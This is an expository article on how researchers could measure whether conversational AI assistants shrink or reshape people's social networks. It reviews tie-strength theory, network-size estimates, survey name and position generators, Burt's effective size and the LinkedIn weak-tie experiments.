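# Measuring whether conversational assistants shrink or reshape people's social networks

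## What could change in a person's network

A conversational assistant is a general-purpose AI chatbot, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that people use mostly for information, advice, writing and work. A companion chatbot, such as a persona on Character.AI, is one that people use mainly for company. People now ask assistants some questions they would once have asked a colleague, a neighbour or a sister, and each of those questions was also an occasion for two people to be in touch. It is hard to establish whether losing these occasions changes anyone's relationships, partly because a typical adult knows several hundred people and would struggle to list most of them.

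### Ego, alters and ties

A personal network consists of one person, called the ego, and the people they know, called alters. A relationship between any two people is called a tie. Researchers usually learn about the network by interviewing only the ego, which takes little effort but leaves gaps. Baek, Porter and Parkinson (2020), in *Social network analysis for social neuroscientists*, give the example of a ten-person community in which one member, Mike, reports who his friends are and which of them are friends with each other. His account omits several of the community's friendships.

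Tie strength is how close a relationship is. The sociologist Mark Granovetter (1973) proposed judging it by a combination of time spent together, emotional intensity, confiding and mutual help. A close tie is a partner, relative or friend a person would turn to with a serious matter. An acquaintance, or weak tie, is someone the person knows by name and meets now and then but is not close to. A bridging tie is defined by position rather than closeness, and links a person to someone whose circle the person's other contacts do not share.

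Suppose Ana has two close friends, Ben and Chloe, who are also friends with each other. She also has two acquaintances. Dev is Ben's cousin, and she meets him at Ben's parties. Farida swims in the next lane on Tuesdays, works for a housing association and knows nobody else in Ana's life. Ana is no closer to Farida than to Dev. If she and Dev lose touch, whatever Dev hears can still reach her through Ben, but if Farida changes pools, Ana loses her only route into Farida's circle. This makes Farida, unlike Dev, a bridging tie. A close friend can also be a bridging tie, such as an old school friend in Lisbon whom nobody around Ana has met.

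Granovetter's case for weak ties was that close friends tend to know one another, so a bridge is more likely to be a weak tie than a strong one. This does not mean that most weak ties are bridges, and he wrote only that "some of those ties will be local bridges".

Writers on social capital also use "bridging" for contact across social divisions such as race, class or politics, and acquaintances do not reliably provide that either. *Segregation in Social Networks Based on Acquaintanceship and Trust* (DiPrete, Gelman and colleagues, 2011) used the 2006 General Social Survey, a national survey of American adults, to compare the people respondents were acquainted with and the much smaller number they trusted. The acquaintance networks were about as segregated as the trust networks. The survey measured segregation as respondents perceived it, and people often do not know how an acquaintance votes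 or whether he goes to church, so actual segregation by politics and churchgoing is probably lower. Still, a count of acquaintances is not a measure of bridging ties.

### How many people there are to lose

Robin Dunbar (2025), in *Why friendship and loneliness affect our health*, describes a personal network as a set of nested circles, each about three times the size of the one inside it. Each circle out to 150 people has a minimum rate of contact, and relationships that fall below it start to slip into outer circles. Dunbar's best-known figure, 150, began as an extrapolation from the brain and group sizes of other primates, and that derivation is weak. When Lindenfors, Wartel and Lind (2021), in *‘Dunbar's number’ deconstructed*, repeated the extrapolation with several methods, they obtained 95% confidence intervals as wide as 4 to 520 people. Their criticism does not apply to the head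 counts from villages, phone logs and surveys that Dunbar also cites, which average 154.

Surveys of how many people someone knows give larger totals because they also count people outside that circle. DiPrete and colleagues estimated that Americans know a median of 550 people, with the middle half knowing between about 400 and 800. McCormick, Salganik and Zheng (2010), in *How Many People Do You Know?*, estimated a median of 472 and a mean of 611 from telephone interviews with 1,370 American adults in 1998 and 1999. DiPrete and colleagues also cite a 2006 survey, funded by the Pew organisation, with separate questions about "very close" and "somewhat close" ties.

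| People in the count | Typical number | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Inner circle, needing contact at least weekly | 5 | Dunbar |
| Next circle, at least monthly (includes the 5) | 15 | Dunbar |
| "Very close" ties outside the household | 15 | Pew survey, in DiPrete and colleagues |
| People the respondent trusts | 17 | DiPrete and colleagues |
| "Somewhat close" ties outside the household | 35 | Pew survey, in DiPrete and colleagues |
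| Relationships with a shared history, at least yearly (includes the 15) | 150 | Dunbar |
| People known by sight or name, with some contact in the past two years | 472 | McCormick and colleagues |
| People known by name whom the respondent would stop and talk to | 550 | DiPrete and colleagues |

On these figures, people trust about 3% of the people they know, or 17 of 550, but that share is uncertain. DiPrete and colleagues also calculated the size of the trusted group another way and got 220. They rejected that figure because large shares of respondents reported trusting ten or fewer people of their own race, and they regard 17 as closer to the truth but probably a lower bound. Estimates of total network size also vary by country and method. In Ukraine, *Size estimation of key populations and ‘bridge populations’* put the average network at 206 to 239 people, depending on which groups entered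 the calculation. Still, 17 people would be less than a tenth of the Ukrainian totals, and even a trusted group of 220 would leave three-fifths of a 550-person network outside it.

The outer part of a network also changes quickly even without technology. According to Dunbar, people replace about one member of their innermost circle of five every ten years, while up to 30% of the members of the other circles move to a different circle or drop out each year. Dozens of people may therefore join, leave or move within someone's network in the year after they start using an assistant, whatever the assistant does. A researcher without a comparison group could easily attribute all of these changes to the assistant.

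### Four meanings of "shrinking"

In the plainest sense, a person's network shrinks when there are fewer people they would recognise by name and greet. This change will probably be the slowest to appear, because people do not forget each other's names as soon as they stop talking.

A person can also know as many people as before but contact fewer of them. In historical data, this is easy to confuse with losing ties. DiPrete and colleagues reviewed earlier work on American time use and noted a decline in the hours people spent socialising with friends and relatives. They judged that much of the decline came from less frequent contact rather than lost ties.

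The mix of people in a network can also change while the number known and the number contacted stay the same. If Ana stops seeing Farida and gets to know another of Ben's cousins, she has as many acquaintances as before but one fewer bridge. The balance between relatives and friends, or between colleagues and neighbours, can shift in the same way.

Finally, ties can go quiet without ending. Levin, Walter and Murnighan (2011), in *Dormant Ties*, call a relationship "dormant" when two people have not communicated for a long time, usually because of a job change or a move rather than a quarrel. They distinguish dormancy from tie strength, which is the closeness built up over the life of the relationship. Dormancy depends only on the time since the last contact, so a former best friend and a former office neighbour can both be dormant ties.

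Researchers tested whether dormant ties keep any value by asking 224 managers in four Executive MBA classes to contact two people they had not communicated with for at least three years, one formerly close and one formerly distant, about an important work project. The 129 who completed both surveys also rated two of their current contacts. Conversations with formerly close contacts took less time than those with current close contacts and produced more unexpected insights and more useful knowledge, which shows that a tie can remain useful after years without contact. However, the managers chose whom to call and presumably skipped people who would not have helped, so the result applies only to the more useful dormant ties and to advice about work.

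Researchers could disagree about whether a person has lost a friend because they define network ties differently. If two friends last spoke two and a half years ago, McCormick and colleagues would count the tie as lost, since they require contact within two years. Levin and colleagues would count it as active under their three-year cutoff, which they admit is arbitrary. DiPrete and colleagues would count it as long as the two would stop to chat in the street.

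### How an assistant could change contact

Displacement by time happens when a technology takes up hours that someone would otherwise have spent with other people. The premise is that time for socialising is scarce. Dunbar uses it to explain why people with too many friends have weaker friendships, since they have to divide the same hours among more people.

Displacement by function happens when a technology meets a need that would otherwise have led someone to contact a person. It can happen even if the technology takes hardly any time to use. A gardener with blight on the tomatoes used to spend twenty minutes asking a neighbour about it and now spends two minutes asking an assistant. A researcher who measured only hours would record eighteen minutes of extra free time and miss the lost conversation. The effect should matter most where contact is already rare. If two people speak once a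 year because one of them knows about tax, a single question to an assistant replaces their only conversation that year.

The opposite prediction also starts from the fact that time is limited. A technology that saves time leaves more of it for other people, and one that makes contact easier reduces the effort each tie takes. The gardener might spend the eighteen minutes with the neighbour anyway, or ask the assistant for help with a long-postponed letter to an old colleague. Li, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Reflecting on Dunbar's numbers*, note that online tools are widely thought to let people manage their relationships far more easily and flexibly than before. In their survey, 906 people divided their social energy in percentages among their closest 5, their closest 15 and their wider 150. The answers differed considerably from person to person, so an hour gained or lost will probably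 affect different parts of different people's networks.

For conversational assistants these mechanisms lead to three rival predictions.

A person's outer network could shrink. People often take practical questions to whoever knows the answer, and a tie that depends on one or two such questions a year may fade if they ask an assistant instead. Close friends and relatives have many other reasons to talk, so losing these questions would hardly affect those relationships.

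Another possibility is that close ties weaken. People spend most of their social time with a few others, so most of the conversations an assistant could replace are with those few, including long ones about worries and decisions. Dunbar reports that emotional closeness between friends falls measurably within a few months when they meet too seldom, though family relationships hold up better. If close ties did weaken, the change would appear first among friends whom someone used to consult every week, while the total number of people they knew would stay almost the same.

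A person's network may also change little, or their contact with others may grow. People appear to compensate for missed contact. Dunbar notes that when they phone someone less often than usual, their next call to that person is about 50% longer. Earlier technology did not obviously change the size of networks. *Do online social media cut through the constraints that limit the size of offline social networks?* found an average of 155 friends among 2,000 regular users of social media and 183 among 1,375 business employees, neither significantly different from 150. This is weak support, because averages from a single survey cannot show whether any individual's network grew or shrank, or who was in it.

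All three could be true at once, of different people, and then an average over the whole population might show nothing.

### Two people who each lose three contacts

Ruth and Owen each know 500 people. A year later each of them has lost touch with three.

Suppose Ruth and Owen each know 500 people and each lose three of those contacts, or 0.6%. Ruth's three were among the five people she would have turned to with a serious matter, so she has lost three-fifths of her closest circle. Owen's were a man from the allotment association, a former colleague he rang every spring about his tax return, and a woman from an evening class who was the only person he knew in the building trade. He has lost well under 1% of his outer network, but if he was hoping to move into building work, he has also lost his one contact who could tell him about a job.

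Existing survey methods would not detect a drop of three people. In an example from McCormick and colleagues, an interviewer asks someone who knows 750 people about several groups of known size, such as twins, diabetics and people named Michael, and the estimate of network size still has a standard error of about 100. A more precise count would find the same drop for Ruth and Owen. To tell Ruth's year from Owen's, an interviewer would have to ask who the three people were, how close each had been, and whether anyone else in the network knew them.

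## 1973 to 1992: why weak ties matter and how strength was measured

Between 1973 and 1992, American sociologists worked out how to measure both closeness and position in a network. They began with Granovetter's argument that the closer two people are, the less likely their tie is to be a bridge.

### Why a close tie is rarely a bridge

*The Strength of Weak Ties* (Granovetter, 1973) starts from the claim that the stronger the tie between two people, the more of their friends they share. Suppose Ana spends 60% of her time with Ben and 40% with Chloe. Even if she arranged these times independently, all three would be together 24% of the time, and Ben and Chloe would soon know each other. They would probably get on, since people tend to resemble their close friends and both are close to Ana. If they disliked each other, Ana would feel the strain too. Little of this applies to Dev and Farida,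 whom Ana sees now and then and has no reason to bring together.

From this he took the rule that if Ana is close to both Ben and Chloe, then Ben and Chloe know each other at least slightly. He admitted that this was an exaggeration and expected his conclusions to hold only to the extent that exceptions are rare. Some evidence suggested they are. The sociologist James Davis had examined 651 sociograms, charts of who names whom as a friend within a group. In 90% of them, two people shared a mutual friend without choosing each other less often than chance would produce.

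A bridge, in the strict sense, is a tie that forms the only path between two people. Suppose Ana is close friends with both Ben and Chloe. By the rule, Ben and Chloe know each other, so Ana can reach Ben through Chloe, and her friendship with Ben is not a bridge. A strong tie can be a bridge only if neither person has any other strong tie, and few adults are in that position. Strict bridges are rare in large networks, so Granovetter also defined a "local bridge", a tie between two people who would otherwise be at least three steps apart. The same proof applies to local bridges.

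New information should therefore tend to come through weak ties. Ana has often heard Ben's and Chloe's news already, because they share so many of her contacts. Granovetter cited two earlier studies in support. In a Michigan junior high school, 851 pupils each ranked their eight best friends, and researchers counted how many pupils they could reach by tracing these choices outwards from small random groups. They reached the fewest by following first and second choices and the most by following seventh and eighth choices. In the other study, volunteers passed a booklet from person to person towards a stranger. When white senders had a Black target, half the chains succeeded if the first Black recipient was the sender's "acquaintance", compared with 26% if the recipient was a "friend". The booklet result is weaker evidence, because senders chose their own recipients, and those who picked a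 friend may have had nobody better placed.

Granovetter also suggested dividing a person's network into two groups, with close ties and acquaintances who are not local bridges in the first, and acquaintances who are local bridges in the second. Dev would then be in the first group with Ben and Chloe, and Farida would be the only one in the second. For a researcher who wants to know whether assistants cut people off from new information, this division is better than close friends against everyone else.

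### Fifty-four job changers

Granovetter's best-known evidence came from professional, technical and managerial workers in a Boston suburb who had recently changed jobs. He took a random sample of 282 and interviewed 100 in person. He asked those who had found the job through a contact how often they were seeing that contact at the time, and reported 54 answers. Nine people (16.7%) had been seeing the contact at least twice a week, 30 (55.6%) less often but more than once a year, and 15 (27.8%) once a year or less. Granovetter concluded that the contact's position in the network mattered more than the contact's motivation to help.

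With 54 people, sampling error alone means the true share of frequent contacts could be between about 9% and 29%. The middle category, which holds more than half the answers, includes both a friend someone has lunch with every Sunday and a former colleague they meet twice a year, so those answers do not show whether the tie was weak. Granovetter had not thought of tie strength as a variable when he did the fieldwork, and he used frequency of contact because he already had the data. He took some reassurance from his interviews. Respondents often corrected him when he asked about a friend ("Not a friend, an acquaintance"), and many of the contacts were old college friends or former workmates whom the respondents had never known especially well.

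Donald Light raised a more serious objection, which Granovetter printed in a footnote. Most of the people anyone knows are weak ties, so most job leads would come through weak ties even if every contact were equally useful. Frequent contacts supplied one lead in six. If they made up less than a sixth of the people a respondent knew, each of them was more likely to supply a job than the average person seen less often. That threshold is 25 frequent contacts for someone who knows 150 people, and about 90 for someone who knows 550. Many people see fewer than 25 others twice a week outside work, so the data are consistent with a close contact being more likely to supply a job than an acquaintance, and with acquaintances mattering because there are so many of them. Granovetter replied that nobody knew how many strong and weak ties people had. He added that if information flowed in proportion to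 the time people spend together, strong ties should supply far more of it than their number alone would predict.

In his interviews, Granovetter traced job information to its source for 64 respondents. Of these, 39.1% had heard directly from the employer and 45.3% through one intermediary. Because information that led to a job usually passed through at most one intermediary, a researcher can learn a good deal from one person's contacts and the people those contacts know, without mapping a whole town.

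In *Weak Ties and the Origins of Network Science*, Watts suspects that many who cite the 1973 article have not read it carefully, and notes that it contains no formulas and only a handful of statistics. The article's lasting contribution is its argument about triangles, which does not depend on the 54 job changers.

### Asking how close people are

Granovetter left it to later researchers to decide how to measure the four components of tie strength and how much weight to give each. Marsden and Campbell took this up in *Measuring Tie Strength* (1984), using survey data on friendships. The data covered how long each friendship had lasted, how often the two friends met, how many topics they discussed and how much they confided. Respondents also rated closeness by describing each friend as an acquaintance, a good friend or a very close friend. Marsden and Campbell treated tie strength as something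 no single question captures, and used statistical methods that compare several imperfect measures of it.

Marsden and Campbell found that closeness was the best indicator of tie strength. They reported difficulties with frequency and duration, and concluded that strength may have two aspects, the time people spend together and the depth of the relationship. They also separated indicators, which are part of a tie's strength, from what Flamino, Szymanski and colleagues (2021), in *A Machine Learning Approach to Predicting Continuous Tie Strengths*, describe as predictors, which are facts such as kinship that only go along with strength. Kinship and being neighbours were only loosely related to strength, so a list of someone's relatives, neighbours and colleagues is a poor guide to whom that person is close to.

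Frequency and duration can mislead as measures of tie strength. Lizardo and Jilbert (2023), in the online textbook *Social Networks*, give the example of a co-worker whom someone sees every weekday and hates. A neighbour greeted over a hedge for fifteen years can score highly on both measures without being a confidant. Among relatives, duration may overstate closeness to a cousin known since birth, while frequency may understate closeness to a sister who emigrated and rings four times a year but is the first person someone would call in a crisis.

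Frequency of contact is still some indication of tie strength. *Inferring Tie Strength from Online Directed Behavior* showed that how often people interacted on Facebook was a good guide to whom they named as their closest friends. But call and text logs do not always indicate how strong a tie is, as the title of *You Never Call, You Never Write* (2015) suggests.

Frequency has a further drawback in research on assistants, because an assistant might change it. Suppose Ruth used to ring a close friend every week for advice and now rings every two months. A researcher who sorts ties by how often people talk would record that Ruth has one fewer close tie and one more acquaintance, even if she and her friend feel as close as before. Across a whole sample, less contact with close friends would look like a loss of close friends and a gain in acquaintances. Researchers can avoid this mistake by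 asking about closeness before people start using the assistant, then keeping those labels while counting contact afterwards.

Closeness is also a flawed measure, because people mean different things by it. *The meaning of closeness to women and/or LGBTQ+ physicists* (Hatcher, Traxler and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1996 survey in which Malcolm Parks and Kory Floyd asked 270 college students what made a friendship close. About 70% mentioned telling each other personal things (self-disclosure), nearly twice the share for any other answer. Frequent interaction came eighth and the length of the relationship eleventh, which fits Marsden and Campbell's doubts about both. But the average student gave three definitions, and women were more likely than men to mention self-disclosure, support and advice. In Hatcher and colleagues' own interviews with 100 physicists, trust was especially prominent.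 Two people's ratings of "very close" may therefore not be comparable, but a change in one person's ratings over time is easier to interpret.

### Structural holes and effective size

Ratings of closeness would identify Ruth's losses, but an interviewer would need a measure of network position to identify Owen's. The sociologist Ronald Burt supplied one in his 1992 book *Structural Holes*. A structural hole is a gap between groups that have no contact with each other, and someone who knows people on both sides can carry information across it. Burt later contrasted this idea, in *Structural Holes versus Network Closure as Social Capital*, with the view that people benefit most from a group whose members all know one another. Granovetter had approached bridges through weak ties, but Burt measured the gaps directly, so a strong tie that crosses a gap counts as much as a weak one.

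Burt called two contacts redundant to the extent that they bring the same information, and called the number of non-redundant contacts the effective size of a network. His original calculation was complicated. Muscillo (2021), in *A note on matricial ways to compute Burt's structural holes in networks*, sets out a simpler version that Stephen Borgatti derived in 1997 for ties that are mutual and either present or absent. If a person has *n* alters, and *t* is the number of ties among those alters, leaving out the ties to the person in the middle, then

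effective size = *n* − 2*t*/*n*

Every tie among the alters has two ends, so 2*t*/*n* is the average number of other alters that an alter knows. If none of ten alters know each other, the effective size is 10. If all ten know each other, there are 45 ties among them, each alter knows 9 others, and the effective size is 10 − 9 = 1, so the ten together count as one source of information.

Suppose a person has ten alters with 15 ties among them. Each alter knows three of the others on average, and the network's effective size is 7. The person then loses touch with two alters. These could be people who know none of the other alters, such as a swimming acquaintance and an old colleague. They could instead be two members of the same group of friends who know each other and three more alters each, so that seven of the 15 ties disappear with them.

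| | Alters | Ties among them | Average known by each alter | Effective size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10 | 15 | 3 | 7 |
| After losing two who know none of the others | 8 | 15 | 3.75 | 4.25 |
| After losing two from the same group of friends | 8 | 8 | 2 | 6 |

The head count falls from ten to eight in both cases, but effective size falls by 2.75 when the two loners go and by 1 when the two friends go. Losing two people can lower effective size by more than two because the formula averages overlap across the remaining contacts, and that average rises without the loners. Effective size is useful for comparing networks, but it is not a literal count of the separate circles someone can reach.

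Burt's measure can also rise when ties are lost. Suppose assistants led everyone to consult their friends less, and five of the 15 ties among a person's ten contacts lapsed. The person would still know all ten, and their effective size would rise from 7 to 8, which would look like an improvement even though their contacts were drifting apart. An interviewer who relies on one person's account can produce the same error without any real change, because people do not know about all the friendships among their contacts. If that person overlooks five of the 15 ties, the measured effective size is again 8.

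Effective size also doesn't reflect tie strength, so losing a partner changes it as much as losing a swimming acquaintance if both know the same number of the others. Calculating it requires a question about every pair of alters. Ten alters make 45 pairs, which an interviewer can cover in a few minutes, but 150 make 11,175. Researchers therefore usually calculate it for the short list of people a respondent names in a survey, and such lists tend to leave out the acquaintances who are most likely to be bridges. Granovetter had complained in 1973 that surveys that sharply limit the number of names discourage people from mentioning weak ties.

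### The LinkedIn experiments

According to Wang and Uzzi (2022), nobody causally tested Granovetter's theory for almost fifty years after his article. Large studies had found that stronger ties were more often associated with getting a job, the opposite of what many readers of Granovetter expected. But people may change whom they talk to when they look for work, so these comparisons cannot show that the ties led to the jobs.

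The professional network LinkedIn provided a test because it had randomly assigned users to different versions of "People You May Know", a feature that suggests new connections. Some versions led users to form more weak ties than others did. Researchers could therefore use only the differences in people's networks that came from the random assignment, not those that came from people's own choices. The experiments covered more than 20 million users in two waves, in 2015 and 2019.

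The researchers measured strength in two ways, by the number of messages two people exchanged and by the overlap between their connections, the quantity in Granovetter's original claim. If *M* is the number of connections two people share, and *D*₁ and *D*₂ are the total number each has, the overlap is *M* / (*D*₁ + *D*₂ − *M* − 2). Two people with 100 and 60 connections, ten of them shared, have an overlap of 10 out of 148, or about 7%. The researchers counted a tie as leading to a job when one person joined a company at least a year after the other had worked there and the two had been connected for at least a year before the move.

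The experimental estimates reversed the ordinary correlations, in which stronger ties again looked better. When tie strength was measured by messages, the weakest ties helped most and the strongest helped least. When it was measured by mutual connections, moderately weak ties helped most. The chance of a job rose with each extra mutual connection up to about ten, then fell. In the 2019 wave, it was too early to observe many job moves, so the researchers looked at applications. Weak ties had the larger effect in industries that use more software, and strong ties in those that use less.

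These experiments are much better evidence than Granovetter's 54 interviews that weak ties help people find work. The evidence applies to people who add connections on a career site, where adding one takes a click. The experiments did not remove anyone's ties, and losing an acquaintance of ten years may harm someone more, or less, than gaining a new one helps. They measured whether people got jobs, so they provide little evidence about advice, company or help in an emergency.

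### Strong bridges

Granovetter's proof that strong ties are not bridges holds only if a person's close friends nearly always know each other. Adults who move for work or study often have close friends in several places who have never met, and each of those friendships can be a bridge. In 2018 Patrick Park, Joshua Blumenstock and Michael Macy studied phone and Twitter records and reported that ties between people who would otherwise be many steps apart were nearly as strong as ties within a small circle of friends.

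Strong ties also carry more information. Lizardo and Jilbert summarise an argument by Sinan Aral and Marshall Van Alstyne that a weak tie is good for simple news from an unfamiliar circle, such as who is hiring, while complicated knowledge needs the frequent conversation and trust of a strong tie. Someone who talks to a close friend every day may also hear more new things in total from that friend than from an acquaintance they meet twice a year. Researchers studying assistants would therefore miss some lost bridges, possibly the most valuable ones, if they looked only among acquaintances.

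### Everyday contact and mood

Acquaintances may also matter for well-being, not just for jobs and information. The psychologist Gillian Sandstrom noticed that brief encounters with a woman who sold hot dogs lifted her mood, and she studied whether other people felt the same. Sandstrom and Dunn (2014), in *Social Interactions and Well-Being*, found that students were happier and felt a greater sense of belonging on days when they interacted with more classmates than usual. To cover all of a day's conversations, Sandstrom gave more than 50 people two clicker counters each (Michigan Public, 2023). For six days they pressed one whenever they talked to someone close and the other whenever they talked to a stranger, an acquaintance or a colleague they seldom worked with, and each evening they entered the totals in an online survey. Contact with weak ties was again related to well-being.

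Because each student's days are compared with that student's own average, the result can't be explained by cheerful people knowing more classmates. But the conversations may have improved the mood, or a good mood may have led to more conversations. Sandstrom and Dunn ran another study in a coffee shop, and Good Medicine's *the surprising power of weak 'social ties'* reprints its abstract. Customers who smiled, made eye contact and chatted briefly with the barista felt better than customers who were as efficient as possible. This supports the idea that the conversation itself helps, at least for a few minutes afterward.

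Granovetter would have classed a barista as an "absent" tie, as he did neighbours who only nod to each other and the vendor who sells someone a morning newspaper, because so little passes between them. This is reasonable for studying how information spreads, but it may leave out much of what matters for belonging. These small exchanges are also among the easiest for an assistant to replace, since many begin with a practical question. Neither a survey of people known by name nor a measure of effective size would detect their loss. Counting conversations with a clicker would, but it would not distinguish ten chats with one barista from one chat with each of ten acquaintances.

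## 1982 to 2010: survey questions that count the people someone knows

A clicker count alone cannot show whether someone has lost an acquaintance or a confidant. From the late 1970s, sociologists developed two ways to ask about the people someone knows in an ordinary interview. In the first, respondents name people and then answer questions about each of them, which gives detail but seldom gets past the twenty people closest to the respondent. In the second, respondents say whether they know people of a certain kind, or how many, without naming them. This method reaches acquaintances but gives very little information about any one of them.

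### Fischer's ten questions

A name generator is a survey question that asks the respondent to list people who fit a description. A single description yields only one sort of person, so the sociologist Claude Fischer used about ten descriptions. For his 1982 book *To Dwell Among Friends*, interviewers visited about 1,050 adults in northern California. They asked who would look after the respondent's home during a trip, who had lately helped with jobs around the house, and whom the respondent had gone out with or had over for a meal. Other questions covered decisions at work, hobbies, personal worries, advice on important decisions and the loan of a large sum of money. The interviewer merged the answers into one list, showed it to the respondent and asked whether anyone important was missing. The respondent then marked the people they felt especially close to. The lists averaged a little under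 twenty names.

These questions suit the study of displacement by function because each describes a need that used to bring two people together. The gardener with tomato blight would name the neighbour under hobbies and probably nowhere else. If the gardener now takes such problems to an assistant, the neighbour drops off next year's list, while a sister named under four headings stays on it under the other three. An interviewer can then read last year's list aloud and ask what happened to the missing people, to distinguish lost ties from forgotten names.

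A list of twenty names is still under 4% of DiPrete and colleagues' median of 550 acquaintances, and nearly all the people on it do something for the respondent. Ana would have little reason to mention Farida, whom she sees only in the next swimming lane.

### "Matters important to you"

Few general surveys have time for ten name generators. In *Network items and the General Social Survey* (1984), Burt proposed using one, with follow-up questions, and expected the whole set of network items to take eleven minutes on average. He chose intimacy as the criterion for naming people, and his draft question asked about personal matters. The survey's designers later changed the wording to "important matters" so that respondents would interpret it more consistently.

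The General Social Survey first used the question in 1985. Interviewers asked respondents, looking back over the last six months, "who are the people with whom you ..." Respondents gave first names or initials. For up to five of these people, the interviewer then asked about sex, age, relation to the respondent, how often the two talked and how long they had known each other. The interviewer also asked whether the people in each pair on this list knew one another. Researchers can calculate effective size from the answers about pairs, though for five people at most.

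Surveys cap the number of names because each extra name adds a round of questions. McGhee Hassrick, Sosnowy and colleagues (2020), in *Social Capital and Autism in Young Adulthood*, limited their network survey to five names for this reason, and it still came to 41 questions. Kelly, Patel and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring Social Networks for Medical Research in Lower-Income Settings*, needed about 20 minutes in Delhi to ask 11 questions about each of up to five people, plus three about the group. A survey with 11 questions about each of 20 people and one about every pair would have 410 questions.

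Removing the cap would not help much, because the question's description of whom to name already keeps lists short. Harvard Magazine's *The people in whom we confide often are not family and friends* (2014) reports that people have an average of about three others with whom they discuss important matters, known as their core discussion network, and that a fifth of the population has nobody. Peter Marsden's analysis of the 1985 answers, *Core Discussion Networks of Americans* (1987), found that these networks were small and centred on relatives, and that their members mostly knew one another. Kelly and colleagues asked for the closest people and got an average of 3.8 names, 80% of them relatives. An interviewer would expect to find such people in Ruth's inner circle, but they would include almost nobody Owen lost.

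### Confiding in people who are not close

The 1985 survey provided no way to test the assumption, made by many researchers, that the people on this short list are a respondent's closest ties. Interviewers asked whether the respondent felt equally close to everyone on the list and, if not, who was especially close. Respondents could therefore report being closer to some people than to others, but not that they weren't close to someone at all.

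*Weak ties and the core discussion network* (Small, 2013) tested the assumption that people discuss important matters with those who are important to them. It used an online survey of 2,000 American adults, with quotas to make the sample representative. Respondents did not consider 45% of the people they named to be important to them. The lists included doctors, co-workers and spiritual leaders. Small proposes two reasons. First, people seek out someone who knows about the matter, such as a doctor about their health. In his earlier study of childcare centres, mothers regularly discussed their children with other mothers there whom they did not consider important to them. Second, people talk to whoever is available when the matter comes up.

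The 45% is open to interpretation. Granovetter counted confiding as one ingredient of tie strength, so by his definition a doctor who hears someone's worries is a slightly stronger tie, even without much affection. But nearly half of the people named would score low on closeness, which Marsden and Campbell found to be the best single indicator of tie strength. The question therefore picks up both close ties and useful ones.

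This mixture matters for research on assistants because assistants can most easily replace the people named for being useful. For example, a woman might name her sister, her doctor and a colleague. Over the next year she asks an assistant about her knee and her employment contract, and at the second interview she names only her sister. A researcher who reads the list as close ties would report that she had lost two of her three confidants. But she still sits next to the colleague, and she has only had two fewer conversations with people she was never close to.

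An empty list is ambiguous too. In *Cloning Headless Frogs and Other Important Matters*, Peter Bearman and Paolo Parigi asked people in North Carolina a version of the question and then what they had talked about. Of those who named nobody, half had nothing to discuss and half had nobody to discuss it with. With assistants, someone might also name nobody because they discussed an important matter with a chatbot. The topics people reported were also less weighty than the question implies, and included eating less red meat and the cloned frogs of the title. Respondents chose whom to talk to by topic, discussing money with a spouse and relationships with other relatives.

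Asking respondents what they discussed with each person they listed does not make the list a good measure of closeness. Brashears (2014), in *"Trivial" Topics and Rich Ties*, found that the other person's role predicted whether support would be available from them, while the topic of conversation did not. Knowing that someone is a respondent's brother or dentist is therefore more useful for judging closeness than knowing that the two discussed health.

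Some later surveys have added to the original question. *Cardiovascular and Metabolic Diseases Etiology Research Center (CMERC) cohort* (Shim, Song and colleagues, 2017) describes a Korean health study whose interviewers record the spouse separately, list up to five other people with whom the respondent discussed important things in the past 12 months, and then ask for one more person who is close and important but not yet listed. They also ask how close the respondent feels to each person. With these additions, researchers can identify a close friend whom the respondent no longer consults and whom the original wording would miss. Interviewer habits and respondent fatigue can still shorten the list, however the questions are worded.

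### Asking about jobs and skills

Nan Lin and Mary Dumin took a different approach in 1986, using a survey from the area around Albany, New York. Their position generator is a list of about twenty occupations, from high to low prestige. The interviewer asks whether the respondent has a relative, friend or acquaintance in each one, and the respondent doesn't have to name anyone. The researcher counts the occupations in which the respondent knows someone, notes the highest prestige score among them, and subtracts the lowest score from it to get the range. If someone knows a lawyer, a nurse and a lorry driver, and those jobs score 75, 60 and 30, the count is 3, the highest score is 75 and the range is 45.

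These questions easily pick up acquaintances, because a respondent trying to think of a bricklayer will search well beyond close friends. Owen's contact in the building trade would be counted, and losing her would change his answer for that trade from yes to no. His two other losses would not show up if he knew anyone else in the same jobs, just as a person who knows four teachers could lose three without changing an answer.

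The range of occupations is also only a rough guide to bridging ties. An electrician who is the respondent's brother-in-law adds an occupation to the list, but he also knows the rest of the family. To distinguish him from Farida, an interviewer would need to ask whether any of the respondent's other contacts know each of them.

The Dutch researchers Martin van der Gaag and Tom Snijders asked about contacts' abilities and possessions instead of their jobs in their 2005 resource generator. A typical item, given in *From hidden populations to social structure* (Lubbers, Völker and Bojanowski, 2026), is "Do you know someone who can repair a car?" The original list had 33 items, including knowing about government regulations, giving advice on legal matters, helping with a house move and lending a large sum of money. For each, the interviewer records whether the contact is a relative, a friend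 or an acquaintance. If several people fit, interviewers usually record only the strongest tie, so an acquaintance who can repair cars is left out if a cousin can too.

This list includes some kinds of help that an assistant can give, such as explaining a regulation or a legal letter, and others that it can't, such as carrying a sofa or lending money. If assistants were reducing the number of people someone knows, people should lose contacts who give advice faster than contacts who give physical help or money, whereas a general decline in sociability would reduce both. However, the question measures whether people have access to help, not whether they use it. Someone who stopped consulting a neighbour about planning rules in January would still truthfully answer yes in December, because they still know the neighbour.

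### The scale-up formula

Neither generator gives the size of a network. The method that does began with a different problem. In 1989 the anthropologist H. Russell Bernard and his colleagues wanted to estimate how many people had died in the Mexico City earthquake of 1985, and asked respondents whether they knew any of the dead. If one acquaintance in a thousand had died, so, roughly, had one inhabitant in a thousand. To do the sum they needed to know how many acquaintances people have, and researchers soon turned the reasoning round. Ask how many people someone knows in groups whose size is on record, and the answer gives the size of the person's network:

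network size = (people known in the groups ÷ total size of the groups) × population

If 2 million people in a country of 330 million have one of a chosen set of first names, a respondent who knows 4 of them knows 4 ÷ 2,000,000 of that group. The respondent presumably knows the same fraction of the whole population, or 660 people.

One person more or less in that answer moves the estimate by 165. McCormick and colleagues give an approximation for the standard error. If *d* is the size of the network and *f* the groups' share of the population, it is

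√*d* × √((1 − *f*) / *f*)

In the example, *f* is 0.6% and the standard error is about 330, half the estimate. Larger groups reduce the error, and most of the reduction comes by the time they cover a fifth of the population, where the error for the same person would be about 50.

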